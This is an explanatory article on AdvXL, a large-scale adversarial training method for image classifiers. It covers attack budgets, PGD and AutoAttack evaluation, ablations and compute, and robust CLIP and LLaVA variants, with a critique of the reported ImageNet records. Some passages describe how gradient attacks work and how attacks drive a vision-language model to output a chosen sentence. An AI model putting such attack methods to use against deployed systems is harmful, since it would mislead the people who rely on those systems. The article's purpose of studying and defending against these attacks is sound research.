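# AdvXL: adversarial training on web-scale data and the ImageNet robustness records it set

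## Adversarial attacks on image classifiers and how robustness is measured

Image classifiers are neural networks that assign labels such as "panda" to pictures. AdvXL is a method for training large classifiers so that small malicious changes to a picture do not change its label. Wang, Li and colleagues introduced it in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, a paper at the 2024 computer vision conference CVPR. The method combines a long, computationally light stage of training on up to a billion web images with a short, computationally intensive one. It set records at the time for robustness on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

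An adversarial attack alters an input slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a model misclassifies it. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images with imperceptible changes that could turn a network's prediction into almost anything. Attackers compute these changes by optimisation. Random noise does far less harm even when it is much larger, as Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) pointed out in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. An adversarial example made for one network often works on another, so an attacker can sometimes attack a model without access to it.

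Researchers therefore report two numbers for a classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain, an ordinary ResNet-50 (a widely used convolutional network) has a clean accuracy of 76.52% on ImageNet and a robust accuracy of 0.00%. The most robust ResNet-50 on the leaderboard, which was trained on adversarial examples, has a robust accuracy of 34.96% but a clean accuracy of only 64.02%. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust models with ordinary ones, finds that the most recent robust models come closer to the clean accuracy of ordinary models than early ones did, but that the gap is still substantial.

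### Perturbation budgets

A robust accuracy means little without the perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make. The size of a change can be measured in several ways. An ImageNet picture at the usual resolution of 224 × 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, consists of 150,528 numbers. An image file stores each as a whole number from 0 to 255, but the budgets below assume values rescaled to between 0 and 1.

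In an l∞ attack, no single value in the image can change by more than a set amount. The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 lets the attacker raise or lower all 150,528 values at once, each by up to four of the 255 steps, or about 1.6% of the full range. A mid-grey value of 128 can end up anywhere from 124 to 132.

An l2 attack limits the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of squares), here to 2. An l1 attack limits the sum of all absolute changes, here to 75. Both let the attacker concentrate the change in a few pixels. The l2 limit allows one pixel to turn from black to white and the l1 limit allows 25, while the l∞ limit doesn't allow any. But a perturbation that uses the full l∞ limit everywhere has an l2 length of about 6.1 and an l1 size of about 2,360, far over the other two limits. None of these sets of permitted changes contains all the others, so a defence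 against one kind of attack may not work against another.

The three values together come from *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, where Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained models against l∞ attacks only and then tested them against all three types. Two of their models were versions of a small ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, that differed in little more than their first layers. The two were almost equally accurate under l∞ attacks (48.6% and 49.5%), but the second was about ten points more accurate under l2 attacks (38.0% and 48.4%) and l1 attacks (14.9% and 24.5%), which an l∞ score alone would not have shown.

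### Adversarial training and its cost

The standard defence is adversarial training: at every step of learning, the developer generates adversarial examples against the current network and trains on those. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses, a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

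$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x_i, y_i)} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big)$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for the perturbation and L for the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most for each image. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the parameters to reduce that maximum loss. If the true maximum is small, no attack within the budget can succeed. Nobody can compute the true maximum for a large network, so training relies on an approximation.

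The usual approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD. For l∞ attacks, one step reads

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The attacker first runs the current image through the network and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, to find whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss. The attack uses only the gradient's sign, because an l∞ budget limits each value separately and the attacker gains most by moving all of them. Each value moves by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection Π then pulls back any value that has left the budget. For example, if a pixel value starts at 120, with a budget of 4 and an α of 3, two positive gradients in a row move it to 123 and then 126, and the projection returns it to 124. PGD-k denotes k such steps, usually from a random starting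 point inside the budget. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced an older attack, the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step the size of the whole budget from the original image, and also used it for early adversarial training.

Each PGD step needs a full forward pass through the network to compute the loss and a full backward pass to compute the gradient. Ordinary training needs one such pair per batch of images to update the parameters. Adversarial training with PGD-k needs k pairs to build the examples and one more for the update, so it takes about k + 1 times as much computation. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) timed a network on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. Ordinary training took 780 minutes and training with PGD-7 took 5,418, about seven times as long, compared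 with the eight times expected from counting passes. They put the slowdown across the literature at 3 to 30 times. The extra work happens only during training, so the finished network runs at normal speed.

The compute needed for a single pass depends on the network, and AdvXL mainly uses vision transformers (ViTs). *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that the transformer, the architecture behind large language models, can classify images well if it receives them as a sequence of patches. These patches are called tokens, by analogy with the pieces of words in a text. An image of height h and width w yields hw/p² tokens for patches p pixels wide (see the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021). A 224 × 224 image in 16-pixel patches therefore gives 196 tokens. Shrinking the image to 112 × 112 reduces this to 49, and a pass takes correspondingly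 less compute.

### Why robustness is easy to overestimate

Computing a classifier's exact robust accuracy requires determining, for every test image, whether any permitted perturbation would cause a misclassification. In the paper that introduced RobustBench, Croce and colleagues (2020) note that this problem is NP-hard, and so in general intractable, even for single-layer networks. In practice, researchers run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. A stronger attack might find adversarial examples that this one missed, so the resulting score is an empirical upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Certified methods prove lower bounds, but these are often well below the true value, and RobustBench does not measure them.

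A weaker attack gives a looser upper bound on robust accuracy. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) rebuilt a published ImageNet defence and measured 38.1% accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack, but only 2.1% when the attack ran for 2,000 steps.

More steps do not always make PGD stronger. PGD usually climbs the cross-entropy loss, and when a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving the attack no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. A gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss lowered its accuracy only to 79.67%, which made the model look almost perfectly robust. The same search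 with a different loss lowered it to 41.16%. Defences that scored well because their gradients were unhelpful to attacks were once common. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on such gradients.

Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each model. The first is a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that starts with large steps. When progress stalls, it automatically halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. The second uses the same search with a loss based on the gap between the scores of the correct class and a chosen wrong class, divided by a spread among the highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves this loss unchanged, which removes the rounding problem. This attack runs once for each of the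 nine highest-scoring wrong classes. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the classification and succeeds if that change fits the budget. The fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes per image and tracks the network's output scores. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that had no random components. In all but one case it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. For 13 models the drop exceeded 10 percentage points, and for 8 of those it exceeded 30.

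RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test. For ImageNet, it runs the attack on 5,000 fixed validation images with an l∞ budget of 4/255. It accepts only classifiers that this kind of test is likely to evaluate reliably. A model must generally have non-zero gradients with respect to its input, because gradient attacks cannot start without them. It must give the same output every time for a given input, since randomness makes the gradient estimates noisy. It must also not solve an optimisation problem while classifying, because computing gradients through the optimisation is very difficult or takes an extreme amount of computation. According to Croce and colleagues, defences that break these rules often make attacks harder to run without making the model much more robust.

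Even a model that meets the rules can get an inflated robustness score. One such model had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, but AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and restarting Square Attack 30 times reduced it to 7.40%. Square Attack had been more effective than the gradient attacks despite using less information, which was a sign that the score was too high. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks, and RobustBench accepts stronger outside evaluations for any entry. Croce and colleagues caution that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use, where an attacker need not respect any of these budgets.

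### Why adversarial training had stayed small

Kurakin and colleagues were the first to apply adversarial training to ImageNet, in 2016. They trained Inception v3, a convolutional network, on 50 machines, and replaced half the images in each batch with adversarial examples from a one-step attack. Against one-step attacks that could change each pixel value by up to four steps, accuracy rose from 27.2% to 74.0%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 0.8 points. Against a multi-step attack of the same size, accuracy was only 7.5%, compared with 5.5% for an ordinary network. Some of the accuracy against one-step attacks also did not reflect robustness. When the attack used the correct label to compute its perturbation, the network could learn to infer the label from the perturbation, and it then scored higher on attacked images than on clean ones. Training on multi-step attacks did not help,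 and Kurakin and colleagues suggested that robustness to them might require much larger models.

Mądry and colleagues made multi-step training work a year later, but on small images. They too found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images. On ImageNet, PGD required far more computation than most organisations could afford. Shafahi and colleagues report that one early project used 53 graphics processors and another used 128.

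Xie and Yuille worked at that scale in 2019. They trained on PGD-30 examples with an l∞ budget of 16 intensity steps and tested with an attack that pushed each image towards a random wrong class, so their scores are not directly comparable with RobustBench's. Dropping clean images from training raised accuracy under a 2,000-step attack from 20.9% to 39.2%. They traced the effect to batch normalisation, a layer that rescales signals using averages over a batch, because clean and adversarial images have different averages. Their results on network depth are more relevant to AdvXL. Going from 152 to 338 layers added 2.4 points of robust accuracy, while the same change in ordinary training added 0.5 points of clean accuracy. Robustness was still rising at 638 layers, long after clean accuracy in ordinary training had levelled off. This is good evidence that robust networks benefit from size,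 but it covers only depth, in one family of convolutional networks, on a fixed set of about 1.28 million training images.

Most research nonetheless stayed with networks like ResNet-50 and datasets like CIFAR-10. By the time of AdvXL, the largest adversarially trained ImageNet models had about 200 million parameters, while ordinary training had produced a vision transformer with 22 billion. Robustness records on CIFAR-10 had continued to rise with the use of 50 million additional images, which suggested that more data would also help. Nobody had yet tried adversarial training with both models and datasets at the scale of current vision models. Wang and colleagues tested whether, and by how much, increasing both helps adversarial training as it helps ordinary training.

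## The two-stage training procedure, choice by choice

AdvXL first pre-trains the network for a long time on small images with weak attacks, then fine-tunes it briefly on full-size images with stronger attacks. The l∞ budget is 4/255.

To choose the settings, Wang and colleagues trained a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet repeatedly, changing one setting at a time. By default, pre-training lasted 200 epochs (passes through the dataset), or 256 million samples, and fine-tuning lasted 20 epochs. They measured clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD-20 with steps of 1/255. This attack is weaker than AutoAttack, so the scores somewhat overstate robustness, but it takes far less computation and the aim was only to compare variants of one recipe. They report one score per variant without error estimates, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

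### Smaller images

Wang and colleagues tried three ways to reduce the number of tokens per image. Random masking drops patches at random, and block masking keeps only one large connected region. Resizing shrinks the whole image, and going from 224 to 112 pixels a side removes as many tokens as masking 75% of the patches. Every variant below then went through the same fine-tuning at full size.

| Pre-training images | Pre-training compute | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-20 accuracy (%) |
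|---|---|---|---|
| Full size, 224 pixels | 1.0× | 75.5 | 54.5 |
| Resized to 160 pixels | 0.5× | 74.7 | 53.9 |
| Block masking, 50% | 0.5× | 72.3 | 52.0 |
| Random masking, 50% | 0.5× | 72.0 | 51.9 |
| Resized to 112 pixels | 0.25× | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| Block masking, 75% | 0.25× | 70.6 | 49.3 |
| Random masking, 75% | 0.25× | 67.3 | 46.5 |
| Resized to 96 pixels | 0.18× | 70.0 | 49.9 |

Resizing images to 112 pixels gave better results than masking half the patches, with half the compute. Wang and colleagues chose 112 pixels as the default. They suggest that resizing loses the least information. For example, a small picture of a dog still shows the whole dog, while a masked one may lack the head.

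Shrinking the pre-training images below 112 pixels isn't worthwhile for this network. Going from 224 to 112 pixels saves three quarters of the pre-training compute and lowers clean accuracy by 2.5 points and robust accuracy by 2.0. Going from 112 to 96 saves only another 7% of the original compute but lowers clean and robust accuracy by a further 3.0 and 2.6 points, respectively.

The compute figures in the table leave out fine-tuning, which takes the same compute in every row. With fine-tuning included, the 112-pixel recipe needs about 38% of the compute of the full-size one, rather than 25%, if each stage's compute is estimated as samples times tokens times passes through the network.

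### Weaker attacks in pre-training

Pre-training with PGD-1 takes half the compute of pre-training with PGD-3, because each batch needs two passes instead of four. After the same fine-tuning, robust accuracy was 52.5% with PGD-1 and PGD-3 and 52.6% with PGD-2. Clean accuracy fell from 73.0% with one step to 71.8% with three.

AdvXL's pre-training attack takes a single step of size 4/255, the whole perturbation budget, which makes it nearly the same as the fast gradient sign method. Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on one-step attacks, and it had almost no robustness to multi-step ones. AdvXL's network did not have this problem, since its accuracy under PGD-20 was already 39.3% before fine-tuning.

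Weak attacks do reduce robustness if they continue into fine-tuning. With PGD-1 in both stages, clean accuracy rose to 75.0% but robust accuracy fell to 50.6%. PGD-2 in fine-tuning gave 73.2% clean and 52.3% robust accuracy, practically the same as the default PGD-3.

### A short stage at full size

After pre-training at 112 pixels, the network had 68.5% clean accuracy and 39.3% robust accuracy. Fine-tuning at 224 pixels with PGD-3 raised these to 73.0% and 52.5%. Larger images and 20 more epochs account for 11.3 points of the 13.2-point gain in robust accuracy, since fine-tuning with PGD-1 already reached 50.6%. The two additional attack steps in PGD-3 account for the other 1.9 points.

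Before fine-tuning, a network can be close to its final clean accuracy but well below its final robust accuracy. For a network pre-trained at 160 pixels, fine-tuning raised clean accuracy only from 74.4% to 74.7%, but it raised robust accuracy from 43.2% to 53.9%.

Wang and colleagues say fine-tuning takes around 60% as much compute as pre-training. Counting tokens and passes gives about 80%, because fine-tuning uses a tenth as many images, with four times as many tokens per image and twice as many passes. They also tried spending the additional compute on longer pre-training instead and report much worse results.

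### Captions in place of labels

ImageNet has a label for every picture, but pictures from the web usually have a line of text at best. AdvXL learns from this text using a method from CLIP, an OpenAI model with an image encoder and a text encoder. Each encoder turns its input into a vector called an embedding, and training brings the embeddings of an image and its caption close together. CLIP can then classify images "zero-shot", without training on the specific categories, by comparing an image's embedding with those of texts such as "a photo of a panda".

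For a batch of n images with captions, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i}\left(\log\frac{\exp(h_i^T \cdot h_i^I/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(h_i^T \cdot h_j^I/\tau)} + \log\frac{\exp(h_i^I \cdot h_i^T/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(h_i^I \cdot h_j^T/\tau)}\right)$$

Here $h_i^I$ and $h_i^T$ are the embeddings of image i and its caption, both scaled to length 1, so their dot product measures how similar they are. The first fraction is the probability of picking the right image for a caption from all the images in the batch, and the second is the probability of picking the right caption for an image. The learned temperature τ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect these probabilities.

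Suppose a batch contains only two pairs and τ is 0.05. A picture of a fox has a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption, "A fox standing on a rock in the woods" (an example from Wang and colleagues), and 0.20 to the other caption. The right caption then gets a probability of 88%. If an attacker swaps the two similarities, the probability falls to 12%, and the picture's term in the loss rises from 0.13 to 2.13.

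To find such a perturbation, the attack computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the pixels, which requires a backward pass through the image encoder only. The text encoder is frozen: it embeds the unaltered captions, and its parameters never change. The embeddings of the captions therefore serve as fixed targets. The attack pushes the picture's embedding away from its caption and towards others, and training adjusts the image encoder to undo this:

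$$\min_{\theta_I} \sum_{(I_i, T_i)} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L\big(f^I, f^T, I_i + \delta, T_i\big)$$

This is the min-max objective of ordinary adversarial training with captions T in place of labels. The minimum is only over the image encoder's parameters, θ_I, so the text encoder isn't trained. A larger text encoder therefore adds little compute, but it doesn't improve accuracy. When Wang and colleagues trained a ViT-L/16 with text encoders of three sizes on LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned web images, clean accuracy was 80.5% or 80.6% and robust accuracy was 62.2% or 62.3%.

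The text encoders and much of the two-stage procedure come from CLIPA, an earlier project by three of AdvXL's four authors. In *An Inverse Scaling Law for CLIP Training*, Li, Wang and Xie (2023) trained non-robust CLIP models on shrunken images and shortened captions, then briefly at full size. With a ViT-L/16 and a quarter of the image tokens, resizing gave a zero-shot ImageNet accuracy of 68.9%, block masking 68.5% and random masking 67.6%. The order is the same as in AdvXL's experiments, but the differences are much smaller.

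Li and colleagues' "inverse scaling law" is that larger models lose less accuracy when they train on fewer tokens. When they resized images to cut the input from 197 tokens to 17, accuracy fell by 6.2 points for a ViT-S/16, 4.3 for a ViT-B/16 and 3.0 for a ViT-L/16. AdvXL's largest models rely on this and pre-train on 84-pixel images in 14-pixel patches. That gives 36 tokens, the same number that was too small for the ViT-B/16 at 96 pixels. AdvXL's ablations cover only the ViT-B/16, so the evidence for using 36 tokens with larger models comes from Li and colleagues' experiments, which didn't use adversarial attacks, and from AdvXL's good final results.

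AdvXL also adopted CLIPA's sequence of image sizes, 84, 224 and 336 pixels. A sequel, *CLIPA-v2* (Li, Wang and Xie, 2023), found that larger models can manage with fewer tokens in fine-tuning too, and reached 81.1% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet with a budget of $10,000. AdvXL nevertheless fine-tunes on full-size images.

### Choice of architecture

At the time, the most robust ImageNet models were ConvNeXt and Swin networks rather than plain vision transformers. Swin is a transformer that compares tokens only within windows of 7 × 7 positions and merges neighbouring positions in its deeper layers. A 112-pixel image split into 4-pixel patches starts as a 28 × 28 grid and shrinks to 3 × 3 by the last stage, smaller than one window. Wang and colleagues could not train Swin effectively on such images without modifying it, so they dropped it.

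They compared ConvNeXt with ViT twice, using the same two-stage recipe:

| Training data | Model | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-20 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-B | 73.9 | 54.2 |
| ImageNet + LAION-400M | ViT-L/16 | 80.5 | 62.2 |
| ImageNet + LAION-400M | ConvNeXt-L | 77.9 | 58.5 |

The evidence for their conclusion that ConvNeXt's advantage disappears with scale is weak. The two base models are about the same size (87 and 89 million parameters), but the ViT-L/16 has 304 million parameters and the ConvNeXt-L only 198 million. The larger ViT would probably do better anyway, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its 3.7-point lead in robust accuracy is due to the architecture. It does show that a plain ViT works well with this recipe at scale, which is all AdvXL needed.

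### The cost of the largest run

AdvXL's largest model is a ViT-g/14 with about a billion parameters. Wang and colleagues pre-trained it on 5.12 billion samples from DataComp-1B, a filtered set of about 1.3 billion captioned web images, which amounts to about four passes through the set. They then fine-tuned it on ImageNet, first at 224 pixels and then briefly at 336. Pre-training used PGD-2, although the ablations had favoured PGD-1. They list the same setting for the smaller ViT-H/14, the only other model whose weights they released.

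A rough estimate of the compute multiplies samples, tokens per image and passes through the network:

| Image size | Samples seen | Tokens per image | Passes | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 pixels | 5.12 billion | 36 | 3 | 91.1% |
| 224 pixels | 38.4 million | 256 | 4 | 6.5% |
| 336 pixels | 6.4 million | 576 | 4 | 2.4% |

Wang and colleagues write that training on all 5.12 billion samples "with full resolution and strong attacks" would have needed about 20 times as much compute. They seem to mean a resolution of 336 pixels, which the actual run used for about 0.1% of its samples. At that size with PGD-3, the estimate is 19.4 times the compute of the actual run, or slightly more counting the growing compute needed to compare every token with every other. At 224 pixels, it is only 8.6 times.

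The 224-pixel figure is more useful because the earlier record models trained at that size. The saving is still large, and nearly all of it comes from the smaller images. Reducing the tokens from 256 to 36 cuts the compute per image by a factor of 7.1, while switching from PGD-3 to PGD-2 cuts it by a factor of 1.3.

Wang and colleagues report that AdvXL's training run used 63.4 × 10¹⁰ GFLOPs (a GFLOP is a billion arithmetic operations), about 12 times the 5.3 × 10¹⁰ used for Swin-L, the previous record holder. They say the same training without their shortcuts would have taken about 250 times the compute of the previous best, or closer to 100 times at 224 pixels. They describe training at this scale as taking thousands of TPU or GPU days.

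These totals do not include the text encoder, which came from an already trained CLIPA model. Counted the same way, training CLIPA's H/14 model took about 40 × 10¹⁰ GFLOPs, about as much as AdvXL's whole ViT-H/14 run (39.6 × 10¹⁰). Wang and colleagues already had that model, so they needed no extra compute to train it, but a team without one would have to train a text encoder or download one. It could probably save compute by choosing a small one, since the text encoder's size made no difference for the ViT-L/16.

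### Robust CLIP models from scratch

In 2025, Zeyu Wang, Cihang Xie and two new collaborators applied the approach to CLIP. AdvXL ends with fine-tuning on ImageNet labels, which produces a classifier for 1,000 fixed categories. Their model, ΔCLIP, trains on captioned web images throughout, so it keeps CLIP's ability to classify zero-shot.

Earlier robust versions of CLIP started from OpenAI's finished model and briefly fine-tuned its image encoder on attacked ImageNet pictures. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) gives the training objectives of the two best known, TeCoA and FARE. TeCoA trains the encoder to match an attacked image with the text for its class. FARE tries to make the encoder robust while preserving the original embeddings, so it can replace CLIP's encoder in a larger system with little loss of quality.

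ΔCLIP, an H/14 model, instead trains on adversarial examples from the beginning, in three stages:

- 5.12 billion samples at 112 pixels with PGD-2
- 512 million at 224 pixels with PGD-3
- 128 million at 336 pixels with PGD-4 and a doubled budget of 8/255

Half the captions are synthetic, and the model also learns to write captions, which helped both clean and robust accuracy in early tests. The text encoder again stays frozen during adversarial training, after learning from unaltered data on the same schedule. This does not address attacks on the text, and *Robustness in Both Domains* argues that CLIP needs a robust text encoder too.

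Under an l∞ attack with a budget of 4/255, ΔCLIP had a zero-shot ImageNet accuracy of 60.0%, compared with 42.5% for the best TeCoA model, 35.4% for the best FARE model and 0% for OpenAI's CLIP. Outside ImageNet the gap was often wider. On a dataset of car models, ΔCLIP classified 88.0% of attacked images correctly, compared with 12.7% for FARE. Wang, Xie and their collaborators suspect that brief fine-tuning on ImageNet makes the older models overfit to it. On satellite images, though, ΔCLIP's robust accuracy was 5.0%, below FARE's 11.1%. ΔCLIP is also larger than the other models, which are all L/14, so these numbers do not isolate the effect of the training method.

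Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) provide a fairer comparison in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They placed different image encoders in LLaVA, which connects an image encoder to a language model so that it can describe pictures and answer questions about them. One was an L/14 encoder with AdvXL-style adversarial pre-training on captions and no ImageNet stage. Under their strongest attack, with a budget of 8/255, its average CIDEr score, which measures agreement with captions written by people, was 41.6, compared with 13.0 for a FARE encoder of the same size and resolution. AdvXL's much larger ViT-g/14, which was fine-tuned on ImageNet, scored only 34.4 under the same attack. It also scored lower than the L/14 on clean images, at 85.7 compared with 96.1. Fine-tuning on ImageNet seems to make an encoder less useful for other tasks.

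Wang, Xie and their collaborators also built LLaVA systems on ΔCLIP. For one version, Δ²LLaVA, they added a second round of adversarial training while the system learned to follow instructions about images. When answering questions about images under attacks with a budget of 8/255, ordinary LLaVA got 0.0% right, a version with FARE 20.7%, one with ΔCLIP 41.1% and the stronger of two Δ²LLaVA models 52.4%. The second round lowered accuracy on clean images from 74.8% with ΔCLIP alone to 69.5% with the stronger Δ²LLaVA. When an attacker with a budget of 16/255 tried to make the model produce a particular sentence, the attack succeeded every time against ordinary LLaVA, 65.0% of the time against the FARE version and 3.3% of the time against the stronger Δ²LLaVA.

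The second round works only with a robust encoder. With OpenAI's CLIP as the encoder, adversarial instruction tuning produced a model that failed completely. Malik and colleagues got a similar result, with the average captioning score on clean images falling from 100.3 to 54.8 and the score under their strongest attack at zero. Δ²LLaVA continues to train the image encoder during this round, at a twentieth of the usual learning rate, but Malik and colleagues found that updating the encoder lowered the captioning score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1. Δ²LLaVA might therefore be more robust with its encoder frozen, although the two teams used different encoders and settings.

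## Checking the record and the claim about unseen attacks

Wang and colleagues compared their two largest models with earlier networks that had also trained only against l∞ attacks. They ran AutoAttack on RobustBench's 5,000 ImageNet images with the usual l∞, l2 and l1 budgets. These are the most important rows of their comparison, with all scores in percent:

| Model | Test image size | Clean | l∞ | l2 | l1 |
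|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L + ConvStem | 224 pixels | 77.0 | 57.7 | 47.0 | 22.2 |
| ConvNeXt-L + ConvStem | 320 pixels | 78.2 | 59.4 | 56.2 | 33.8 |
| Swin-L | 224 pixels | 78.9 | 59.6 | – | – |
| AdvXL ViT-H/14 | probably 336 pixels | 83.9 | 69.8 | 69.8 | 46.0 |
| AdvXL ViT-g/14 | probably 336 pixels | 83.9 | 71.0 | 70.4 | 46.7 |

The Swin-L comes from a 2023 benchmarking study by Chang Liu and colleagues, and the ConvNeXt-L comes from Singh and colleagues. A ConvStem is a short series of small, overlapping convolutions that replaces the layer that cuts the picture into separate patches. The ViT-g/14 leads the Swin-L by 11.4 points under l∞ attacks, and the ConvNeXt-L at 320 pixels by 14.2 points under l2 and 12.9 under l1 attacks. Wang and colleagues had no l2 or l1 scores for the Swin-L.

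The AdvXL paper lists the ViT-H/14 at 304 million parameters, but this seems to be a mistake, because that is the size of a ViT-L/16. Both models were trained on the same number of images with the same attacks, so their compute should be roughly proportional to their size. The ViT-H/14 took 62% of the ViT-g/14's compute, which implies about 630 million parameters, the usual size of a ViT-H.

### The l∞ record

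With 5,000 test images, the sampling error on a score of 71.0% is about 1.3 points either way, so chance can't explain a lead of 11.4 points. Chance could explain part of the difference between the two AdvXL models, which is 60 images under l∞ attacks and 30 under l2 attacks.

Roughly 4 points of the ViT-g/14's 11.4-point lead over the Swin-L in robust accuracy come from higher clean accuracy, and the rest come from greater resistance to attacks. The ViT-g/14 keeps 85% of its correct answers under attack, while the Swin-L keeps 76%. If the ViT-g/14 also kept only 76%, its robust accuracy would be about 63.4%, roughly 4 points above the Swin-L's.

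Larger test images probably help too. They give an l∞ attacker more values to change, but they also give the network more detail. Singh and colleagues tested a ConvNeXt-B trained at 224 pixels and measured robust accuracy of 56.1% at that size, 57.3% at 256 pixels and 56.6% at 320. The larger ConvNeXt-L gained 1.7 points at 320 pixels, and a similar gain for the Swin-L would reduce AdvXL's lead to just under 10 points.

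An earlier checkpoint of the ViT-H/14, from before the final training stage at 336 pixels, allows a comparison at 224 pixels. It had a robust accuracy of 68.2% under PGD-20. AutoAttack would have lowered this figure, so the checkpoint's lead over the Swin-L was at most about 8.6 points, which is still large for this benchmark. The finished ViT-H/14 leads by 10.2 points.

### Reliability and the missing leaderboard entry

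AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, which can mislead, as it did for a model built on the Swin-L. MeanSparse adds a component to a trained robust network to suppress small variations in its internal signals. *VanillaBench* reports an AutoAttack score of 62.12% for the MeanSparse Swin-L, which would make it better than the original. But the model table Croce and colleagues maintain lists it at 58.92%, below the original's 59.56%.

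The lower number probably comes from an attack adapted to the added component. RobustBench shows both kinds of score for another MeanSparse model on CIFAR-10. That model scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but 73.10% under an attack that replaces the component with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. The same network without MeanSparse scores 73.71%.

Wang and colleagues report no attacks adapted to AdvXL, but there is less reason to expect such a drop because their models are plain vision transformers with no extra component to hide the gradients, and they meet RobustBench's rules. Wang and colleagues have released their AutoAttack script and the weights, so others can repeat the test or try stronger attacks.

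AdvXL does not seem to be on RobustBench, where it would have been first by a wide margin. In a copy of the model table from February 2026, the most robust ImageNet model is another Swin-L, at 59.68%. The table leaves out a few models from the full leaderboard, but *VanillaBench*, from July 2026, covers the leaderboard's 30 robust ImageNet models, and its highest score is MeanSparse's 62.12%.

AdvXL is probably missing from the RobustBench leaderboard because nobody submitted it, as RobustBench relies on developers to submit their models. The leaderboard's top ImageNet result is about ten points below the actual record, since AdvXL reached 71.0% and a later result, from October 2025, is 71.54%.

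### How image size changes l2 and l1 attacks

If an attacker alters a picture and then enlarges it from 224 to 336 pixels on each side, the picture looks the same, and the l∞ size of the perturbation stays the same because no value has changed by more than before. But the perturbation now covers 2.25 times as many pixels, so its l1 size is 2.25 times as large and its l2 size is 1.5 times as large. An attack that only just fit the l1 and l2 budgets at 224 pixels therefore exceeds the same budgets at 336.

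With fixed budgets, an attacker must therefore make fainter changes to a larger image. An l2 budget of 2 allows every value to change by about 1.3 of the 255 intensity steps at 224 pixels, but only 0.9 at 336. With an l1 budget of 75, the average change falls from 0.13 steps to 0.06.

When the test images grew from 224 to 320 pixels, the ConvNeXt-L's accuracy rose by 9.2 points under l2 attacks and 11.6 under l1 attacks, but by only 1.2 points on clean images. Singh and colleagues also tested smaller models with an l2 budget that grew in proportion to the image's width, which keeps the average change per pixel constant, and most of the gain disappeared.

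They don't consider the growing budget clearly fairer, because it lets the attacker make larger changes to individual pixels. At a resolution of 336 pixels, the l2 budget would be 3, enough to turn three pixels from black to white instead of one.

Wang and colleagues do not state which image size they used to test AdvXL. The most likely size is 336 pixels, since both models finished their training on images of that size. In that case, the attacks on AdvXL were slightly weaker than those on the ConvNeXt-L at 320 pixels. Extrapolating from the ConvNeXt-L's own gains suggests that the extra 16 pixels add only one or two points. If the test images were smaller than 320 pixels, AdvXL faced stronger attacks than the ConvNeXt-L, and the margins understate its lead.

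Image size therefore explains little of the 14.2- and 12.9-point margins. It does raise the 70.4% and 46.7% scores, so they are not comparable with scores at 224 pixels.

### A missing competitor

The choice of competitor affects the margins more. Singh and colleagues had also trained a ViT-B with a ConvStem, which Wang and colleagues left out of their comparison. It has only 87 million parameters, and at 224 pixels it scored 54.7% under l∞ attacks, 56.3% under l2 attacks and 32.1% under l1 attacks. Its l2 and l1 scores nearly matched those of the ConvNeXt-L at 320 pixels, even though the ViT-B faced stronger attacks.

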